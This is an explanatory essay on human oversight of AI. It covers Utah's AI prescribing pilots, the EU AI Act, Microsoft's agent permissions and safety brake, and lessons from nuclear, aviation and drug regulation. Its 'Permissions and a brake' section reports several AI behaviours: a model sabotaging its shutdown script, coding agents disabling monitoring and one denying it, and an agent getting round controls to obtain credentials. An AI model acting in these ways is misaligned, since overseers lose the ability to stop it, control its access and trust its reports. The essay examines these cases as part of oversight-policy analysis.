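### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is reducing human review more deliberately. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week.

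By the last stage, physicians measure how well the system works but can no longer prevent most individual mistakes. Patients' main protection is the limit on what the AI can prescribe. It must choose from preapproved topical treatments and cannot treat severe acne, so a wrong choice will usually mean that a patient uses the wrong cream for a few weeks.

A separate pilot by the company Legion sets numerical conditions for relaxing physicians' review of prescription renewals. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests beforehand, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99% before the pilot moves to monthly random samples.

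Automation bias could inflate those agreement rates if physicians see the AI's answer first. Suppose the AI gets 12 of the 250 requests wrong and physicians notice a third of its errors. They object four times, so the agreement rate is 98.4% and the pilot moves on even though the AI is wrong almost 5% of the time.

But disagreement doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. In the first five months of a third pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals recommended by Doctronic's AI system. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So the second physician sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputes, although the sample was small. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Department of Commerce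 sensibly asks companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with one another.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Episodic review seems tolerable for acne cream. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, raises a more serious worry, which she calls "scope creep". TechTarget reports her warning that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. If Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 600th patient, the earlier reviews would be weak evidence about the new model, and the physicians ought to restart their reviews.

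Utah's permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What European law requires

More generally, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use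 high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This covers most of what a supervisor needs, but the requirement on automation bias looks weak. The doctors in Pakistan had studied AI for 20 hours and still did worse when AI gave them bad advice. Requiring two people to confirm a match is more promising, if they decide separately.

Article 14 applies to frontier models only indirectly, because the Act defines high risk mainly by how people use a system. If a company builds a tool on Heron to screen job applicants, the article applies to the tool. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to Heron itself, but they have no equivalent of Article 14. An agent doing research inside Heron's developer would normally fall outside the article, even though July's attack began with agents inside a developer. The European Commission's proposed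 amendments would also postpone the article's duties, in some cases until December 2027.

### Permissions and a brake

Microsoft wants software outside the model to enforce limits on agents. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. For example, an agent that processes invoices could open the invoice folder but not the payroll folder. If it tried to open the payroll folder, the file system would block it, and the log would record which agent had tried and who was responsible for it. Investigators might never be able to identify the agent if a thousand of them shared one account.

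Under Microsoft's framework, firms should treat agents as "insider risks", much as they would an employee who might misuse access (Zorz, 2026, *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks*). Several recent failures support this. When agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests took unsanctioned actions, their written instructions set limits on what they could do, but the network did not enforce those limits. Microsoft also counts its own Azure SRE Agent among the year's failures, which got round controls to obtain credentials and stored them outside the intended process.

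External controls still depend on the people who set them up. According to guidance from Canada's AI safety institute, cited by Zorz, a misconfigured sandbox was the main cause of seven of eight documented containment incidents. Microsoft's approach would therefore replace some trust in the model with trust in engineers, who can at least check one another's settings before the agent starts.

For high-consequence systems, Microsoft proposes a "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. Isolation would let investigators study an agent that is too risky to leave connected. For the highest-stakes systems, the company wants evidence from realistic trials that the brake doesn't rely on the AI and that the AI has no way to override it.

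Recent cases support these conditions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, so a script that the model can edit is not a reliable way to stop it. Zorz reports that this year two OpenAI coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring tool, and one of them denied it.

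A brake also becomes harder to use as people come to depend on the system. A hospital that no longer has enough pharmacists to process orders by hand can't easily switch Heron off in the middle of the night. A realistic test of the brake would include running the hospital for a day without Heron.

### Faster than anyone can read

Suppose Heron writes 75 words a second and a careful reader reads 250 words a minute. It would take 18 people to read one agent's output as it appears, and 18,000 to keep up with a thousand agents. If a rule required a person to approve everything, people would approve most of it without reading it. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) makes a similar argument about academic papers. Because AI can produce papers faster than people can read them, Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review them.

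AI reviewers can help people but not fully replace them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. About 82% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct. But the AI reviewers repeated one another's specific criticisms about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers, so adding another AI reviewer helps less than adding another person. A panel of three AI reviewers also found only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made.

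People don't have to check every action, which is the best answer to the problem of speed. If Heron's agents take 10 million actions a day, perhaps one in 100,000 would be both important and hard to undo, such as deleting backups, sending data outside the company or giving another agent more permissions. That leaves 100 decisions a day, which seven people could divide among themselves and spend half an hour on each.

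The outcome then depends on how the company picks those 100. In the Doctronic pilot, the AI must pass complex cases to a physician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). This works when the AI recognises that a case is complex, but a case it wrongly considers simple will never reach the physician. A fixed rule that other software enforces is safer, such as one that stops any agent from connecting to an outside computer without approval. Such a rule, properly enforced, could have stopped July's attack. A reviewer looking only for dramatic decisions might have ignored the agents' early steps, such as leaving notes for one another.

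But some important decisions never involve a single action that software can hold for approval. Suppose Heron's agents run a year of experiments and summarise the results for managers, who make every major decision themselves but depend on the summaries for information. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a small example of how this can go wrong. An AI-written review seemed competent at first, but it had left out eleven of its assigned papers, and only a reader who knew the field could spot the omission.

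Human oversight probably becomes a formality when a rule requires people to approve everything a fast AI system does. It can remain real for a short list of actions that software holds until a person decides whether to allow them. AI research is hard to oversee this way because much of its risk comes from small improvements adding up, which is one reason some proposals limit automated research directly.

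### Deciding how capable AI may become

People can take months to decide what an AI system may do, so the speed of AI weakens this kind of control least. In a modest example, the terms of Utah's Doctronic pilot forbid the AI to handle controlled substances or start new prescriptions. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the far more ambitious proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to set such a limit.

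*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on such limits. The limits would be "evolving", and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

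A limit that moves can constrain a developer if someone else decides when it moves. If the developer judges its own safeguards, the proposal resembles the safety frameworks that companies already write, but if a public authority judges them, the proposal is close to a licence for each new level of capability.

The proposal refers to perplexity as a standard for tracking progress. This is an awkward measure of whether people remain in control, because perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, not how many copies are running or what they can access. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still run a million agents, which might do together what none could do alone, as July's attack suggests.

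## How nuclear power, aviation and medicines are made safe

In the United States, no company may start a reactor, put an airliner into service or market a new medicine until a public authority approves. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that in industries like these, a government agency typically decides how much risk is acceptable, the company has to show that its product meets that standard, and inspectors check that it continues to. Governments often built these systems only after an accident had harmed the public.

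### Licensing a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the agency's two routes to a licence. On the older route, a company applies for a construction permit and later for permission to operate the plant. On the newer one, which dates from 1989, a combined licence covers both stages.

Either way, the company has to make the case for safety in a safety analysis report, which describes the design and site, works through hypothetical accidents, and explains what would prevent each one or limit the harm. NRC staff check the report against the regulations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, does its own review and writes to the commissioners. The NRC must also hold a hearing, although since May its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) has given it more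 freedom in how to conduct one.

A company with a combined licence can't operate its reactor until the NRC verifies that the finished plant has passed the inspections, tests and analyses listed in the licence. The licence also specifies the results they must produce, so the company knows before it starts building what it will have to prove.

A reactor designer can also have a standard design certified for use at many sites. NuScale, an American company, did this for a small reactor. The NRC staff finished their review in August 2020, after the planned 42 months, but the certification became final only in January 2023. The design was the seventh cleared for use in the United States, according to Fortune (2023).

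NuScale told Global Construction Review that it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million working hours preparing its application. The regulator's work costs much less. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for a design certification, which would cost about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour. A combined licence took about half as many hours.

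The length of a licence review may matter more to a developer than the fee. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced reactors, cited NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the older route. It argued that newer, simpler designs would attract investors and customers only if reviews took one to three years.

### Putting numbers on a meltdown

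Reactors, like chemical plants, rely on defence in depth. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel holds the tubes, and in most designs a containment building surrounds the vessel. Regulators also favour thinly populated sites and require emergency plans in case every barrier fails.

For the industry's first two decades, nobody could calculate how much safety these layers provided. Engineers made cautious assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents and designed plants to withstand them. In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a way to estimate the odds of an accident. An analyst lists the events that could start an accident, then multiplies the probability of each by the probabilities that the successive safeguards fail.

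Take a plant that loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the crew won't restore power before the batteries run out and the core overheats. In any year, the probability that this sequence will damage the core is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000

But the calculation treats the two generators' failures as independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and disables both generators. The flood adds a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 50 times the risk from the first sequence. An analyst who left out the flood would greatly underestimate the risk, however precise the calculation.

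The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes two that limit the risk from a plant relative to other risks people face. For someone living within a mile, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Other accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first goal allowed a risk of about 5 in 10 million a year.

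These goals are hard to apply to a design, so the NRC also uses simpler measures. The chance of severe core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 for each year a reactor operates, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material below 1 in a million. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the one-in-a-million target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent. They turned instead to a target that containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents.

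The American figures are safety goals, although Behrens and Özcan describe them as requirements. In 1990 the commissioners decided that the estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing standards, and the NRC later restated its policy that the goals are not limits. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough. A plant gets its licence by complying with those rules. The agency presumes that compliance will give the public "adequate protection", a phrase that Congress left undefined in 1954. The NRC can order any change a plant needs for adequate protection. To require an improvement beyond that, it generally has to show that the gain in safety is substantial and justifies the cost.

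According to Behrens and Özcan, France's threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one, while Britain relies less on numbers. A British operator must show that it has reduced the risk to the point where further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

### Inspectors next door

Since 1978 the NRC has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, who visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. The NRC had about 150 of them in 2022. They usually live nearby, so the agency discourages them from attending social events with plant staff and reassigns them after seven years at most.

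The NRC is now reducing inspection. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, with related measures, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, though it kept the two resident inspectors at each plant, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. In April the NRC approved plans to roughly halve the resources for inspecting plants' security. It cited 25 years of safe operation. That record supports the cuts only if the plants would have been as safe with less inspection, which nobody has yet tested.

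The nuclear industry also checks itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the companies' chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Utilities accept this partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all.

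Even so, everyone involved can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through the cracks and evaporated, and the boric acid it left behind had corroded the metal, the NRC explains. Only 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel remained where 165 millimetres of carbon steel should have covered it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A resident inspector had seen evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid two years earlier.

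If the workers hadn't found the cavity by chance, the reactor might have lost its coolant. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the official findings, reports that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. The inspectors' access to the plant didn't help because they did not recognise what they saw.

### Nuclear power's record and the failure at Fukushima

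Nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with about 25 for coal, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020). A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The nuclear figure is based on 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but some reports put the eventual toll as high as 60,000. With that toll, nuclear power's rate would be about 0.7, still far below coal's.

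Meltdowns have been more common than the American goal of one per 10,000 reactor-years might suggest. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, counts three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan involved three reactors, so the total is five badly damaged cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because four of the five were outside the United States and many were old designs. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* cites estimates from the early 2000s of one core damage accident per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years. It cautions that the observed frequency depends heavily on the period chosen.

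Fukushima was a real case of the flood in the earlier calculation. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. A parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, both knew the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines. Scientific American reported that the regulator left TEPCO to act on its own initiative instead of demanding the work. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the inquiry described their relationship as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control.

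*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry, which let serious problems persist while everyone followed the formal procedures. It also notes that American law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Fear of lawsuits is therefore a limited deterrent, and safety depends heavily on the regulator.

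### Certifying an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that it has met them. The company then analyses the design, tests the parts and flies prototypes, with FAA pilots on some of the flights. The factory needs a separate approval, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

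Certifying a completely new aircraft type usually takes five to nine years. The Boeing 787 took about eight years and 200,000 hours of FAA staff time, slightly more than the NRC spends on an average reactor design. The manufacturer pays for the test aircraft and most of the engineering, and the whole programme can cost it billions of dollars.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out how safe systems such as flight controls have to be. Engineers work out what could fail and grade each failure by its effects, and failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

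| Grade | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can't be relied on to cope, or a few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

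The figure of one in a billion comes from some rough British reasoning about Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the new aircraft to do better than that, so its systems had to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft could have at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

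1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in total. A kind of failure that only just meets the target has about a 9% chance of happening in that fleet. If there were 100 such kinds of failure, they would cause nine crashes on average. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

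Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers rely on backups. If each of three independent hydraulic systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three will fail in that hour is 1 in a billion. The FAA does not accept this calculation alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, almost regardless of how unlikely it is, and that engineers look for events that could disable several systems together. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board.

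### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the arrangement saves time, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated nearly 90% of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing.

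The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS could move this part by 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing increased this to 2.5 degrees, and the software could act repeatedly. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

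Boeing had not graded a malfunction of this software as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. That assumption allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor despite the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Boeing also got the FAA's agreement to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. It estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

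The review took five years and 110,000 hours of FAA staff time, but the officials did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, with results he considered catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. A congressional inquiry blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for delegating too much.

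Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees in 2020 and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. In its current guidance, the FAA also asks for clearer records of how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. The agency still relies on delegation because it would otherwise need thousands more engineers.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

A regulator that investigated crashes might have to find fault with its own decisions, so in the United States a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them. It can't write rules or fine anyone. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, which the FAA may reject but has to answer. Lawyers can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to treat its investigators as opponents.

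Crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, so the aviation industry also studies near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

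Flying has become much safer. From 2018 to 2022, about one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a commercial flight, compared with one in 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. Better engines, radar and training account for much of the improvement, so regulation explains only part of it. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA had records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there, but had not acted on these warnings.

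### Testing medicines on people

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for the trial and its laboratory results, which usually include tests on animals. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must give informed consent.

Drug trials grow as evidence accumulates. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in perhaps 300 to 3,000 patients, usually assigning the treatments at random so that the groups are comparable. If an early phase goes badly, few people will have taken the drug. Only about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval,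 and those that do take about ten years from that point.

The company then submits all its findings to the FDA, whose scientists reanalyse the data and may inspect the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The FDA aims to finish a standard review within ten months and an urgent one within six, after a preliminary check of up to 60 days. The application fee was about $4.3 million in 2025. Estimates of the total cost of developing a new drug range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion, including spending on drugs that fail.

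American law has required substantial evidence that a drug works since 1962. The Food and Drug Administration weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for the patients who would take it, rather than applying a fixed limit on acceptable harm. It may therefore approve a cancer drug with severe side effects but reject a headache pill that occasionally damages the liver.

The law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 cases, mainly because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data instead of approving the drug.

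### What trials miss

If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular side effect, the 3/*n* rule from the section on testing implies only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial. If 10 million people later took the drug, that side effect would harm about 1,000 of them.

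Monitoring therefore continues after approval. Manufacturers have to report the side effects they learn of, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA also searches insurance claims and medical records for patterns. It can require further studies, order stronger warnings, restrict who may prescribe a drug or withdraw its approval. Of 222 new medicines it approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 were later withdrawn or received a prominent new warning or another safety alert. Only three of them left the market for safety reasons, so most of the later discoveries changed how doctors used a drug without removing it from the market.

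The painkiller Vioxx shows what happens when this follow-up is weak. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The next year, a large trial found that patients who took it had several times as many heart attacks as those who took an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA wanted a stronger warning but could not order one, and it negotiated with Merck until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a comparison with a placebo confirmed the danger.

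About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then. A study led by an FDA scientist, David Graham, estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA had enough evidence to worry about Vioxx years earlier, but its strongest powers applied before approval. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order new warnings and studies.

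### Dangerous germs and large banks

Recent proposals for frontier AI copy two other safety systems. Laboratories that handle microbes follow a scale of four biosafety levels, which federal health agencies set out in a shared manual. At level 1, students can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 covers germs such as salmonella and adds restricted access and protective cabinets. Level 3, for diseases such as tuberculosis that spread through the air, adds sealed rooms with controlled airflow. At level 4, scientists who study Ebola wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets in an isolated part of the building. The right level depends on the experiment as well as the germ, since procedures that create a fine spray are riskier.

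The manual is guidance, but laboratories that receive federal money generally have to follow it. A separate law requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs to register and be inspected, and officials can suspend their work. The scale protects people only if scientists know what they are handling. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which co-writes the manual, sent anthrax to colleagues in less secure laboratories because they wrongly believed they had killed it. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none became ill.

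Bank regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks. The examiners work on one bank full time, often from offices inside it. They read confidential records, question managers and grade the bank in secret, partly because a bad grade could cause customers to panic. They can tell the bank to correct a weakness, and their agency can then fine the bank, limit its business or order it to stop a practice.

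Regulators don't always use those powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved criticisms from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had noticed that rising interest rates threatened the bank but had not made it fix the problem.

### Proof, risk, inspection and the power to stop

Reactors, aircraft and medicines all need approval before use, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The table compares the American systems with the position of frontier AI in early December 2026.

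| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what? | The company must show that a plant meets the rules before it operates | The manufacturer must show that a design meets the rules before it enters service | The company must show that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | No US developer needs approval for a release, but state laws require some to publish safety plans and assessments |
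| What risk is acceptable? | "Adequate protection", with a goal of less than one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years | No catastrophic single failures, and about one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | No fixed number, because it depends on the benefit to patients | No official limit, so each company sets its own thresholds |
| Who inspects? | Resident and visiting NRC inspectors, and the industry's own institute | FAA staff, and manufacturers' employees acting for the FAA | FDA staff, who inspect factories and trial sites | Company staff and outside testers whom the company admits, with compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 |
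| Who can stop it? | The operator or the NRC | The airline or the FAA | The company or the FDA, which can halt a trial or withdraw approval | The developer, or the European Commission within the EU, but no US regulator has a specific power to block a model |

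## Which lessons carry over to AI

People who want AI companies to learn from older industries disagree about what to copy. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, mainly wants different habits inside the companies. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this is becoming too dangerous as AI grows more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

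Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, put more weight on public rules. In September she pointed to the thousands of standards and regulations that govern how people build and service aircraft and manage airports. She argued that without such assurances, passengers and crew would not board, and civil aviation would never have grown. She expects AI to need "similar set-ups" in time, but says the safeguards still need research and testing (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

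In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj presents nuclear power as a model of self-regulation. He describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness pushes the rest to follow. He thinks government regulation remains essential but that the companies could act sooner, as the nuclear industry did.

Nuclear companies depended on one another's safety. The Tony Blair Institute, for example, dates the start of nuclear power's decline to the accident at Three Mile Island. Most American utilities also had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they learned, and the NRC could shut a plant that ignored the industry's own inspectors. AI companies, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and no US regulator has a specific power to block their models. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation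 work?* (2026) concludes that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### The argument from analogy

The comparison with nuclear power has been common in Washington since at least May 2023, when Senator Peter Welch told a hearing that "you don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license", as Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, recounts. Set out in full, the argument has three steps:

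1. Reactors, aircraft and medicines can cause great harm, and regulation has made them much safer.
2. Frontier models resemble them in the ways that allow the regulation to work.
3. Similar regulation would therefore make frontier models safer.

The first step is mostly right, although better engines and radar also made flying safer. The second is much more doubtful. Supporters often defend it by pointing out that AI is dangerous too, which is a reason to want protection but doesn't show that a particular kind will work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to use them for AI only if the techniques that made them useful are adopted too.

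Many academics have compared AI with nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain. Critics object that nuclear weapons involve centralised control and clear physical constraints, which AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues try to avoid this objection by comparing AI with civil nuclear power. They favour choosing a separate tool for each kind of harm rather than copying any one industry's system. That seems sensible, because AI's differences from the older technologies weaken some tools and barely affect others.

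### No failure rate to calculate

An engineer can estimate how often a reactor's backup power will fail because people have measured how often generators fail. Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, consists of billions of numbers, none of which has a failure rate. So its developer can't calculate a figure like one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. If a regulator demanded one, the developer would probably have to guess.

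Aviation already has this problem with ordinary software. Engineers develop a program more rigorously the worse the effects of a fault would be, rather than assigning it a failure probability. Kierans and colleagues explain that the main standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets an auditor trace each requirement into the code. Auditors can't do this with Heron, because nobody can trace a requirement such as "never attack a real company" into its parameters.

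The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe still works for AI, because regulators can apply it without estimating a probability. They could require that no single failed safeguard would let Heron reach the internet. Engineers can also measure the reliability of the ordinary equipment around the model, such as the network barrier and the shutdown switch. Drug testing may be the closest precedent. Chemists can't predict all of a drug's effects from its molecule, so companies test it on gradually larger groups, and a developer could release a model in similar stages.

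### No single use to approve

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, so it can weigh the benefits and harms for those patients. It can do much the same for narrow AI. By May 2024 it had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. But people might use Heron to summarise a contract, write a virus scanner or advise a farmer. Nobody can add up the benefits and risks of all its uses, so calling Heron "safe" in general would mean little.

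A regulator can still limit one hazard across all uses, such as how much Heron helps a novice make a biological weapon. Medical and aviation regulators can also keep approving products built on Heron for particular jobs.

### A successor before the review ends

NRC staff spent 42 months reviewing NuScale's reactor design. If a new Heron appeared every six months, seven generations would appear during a review that long. Real developers also move quickly. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time (Fortune, 2026). Long reviews of a single design make little sense at this pace, and few models will stay in use long enough to build a safety record like a reactor's.

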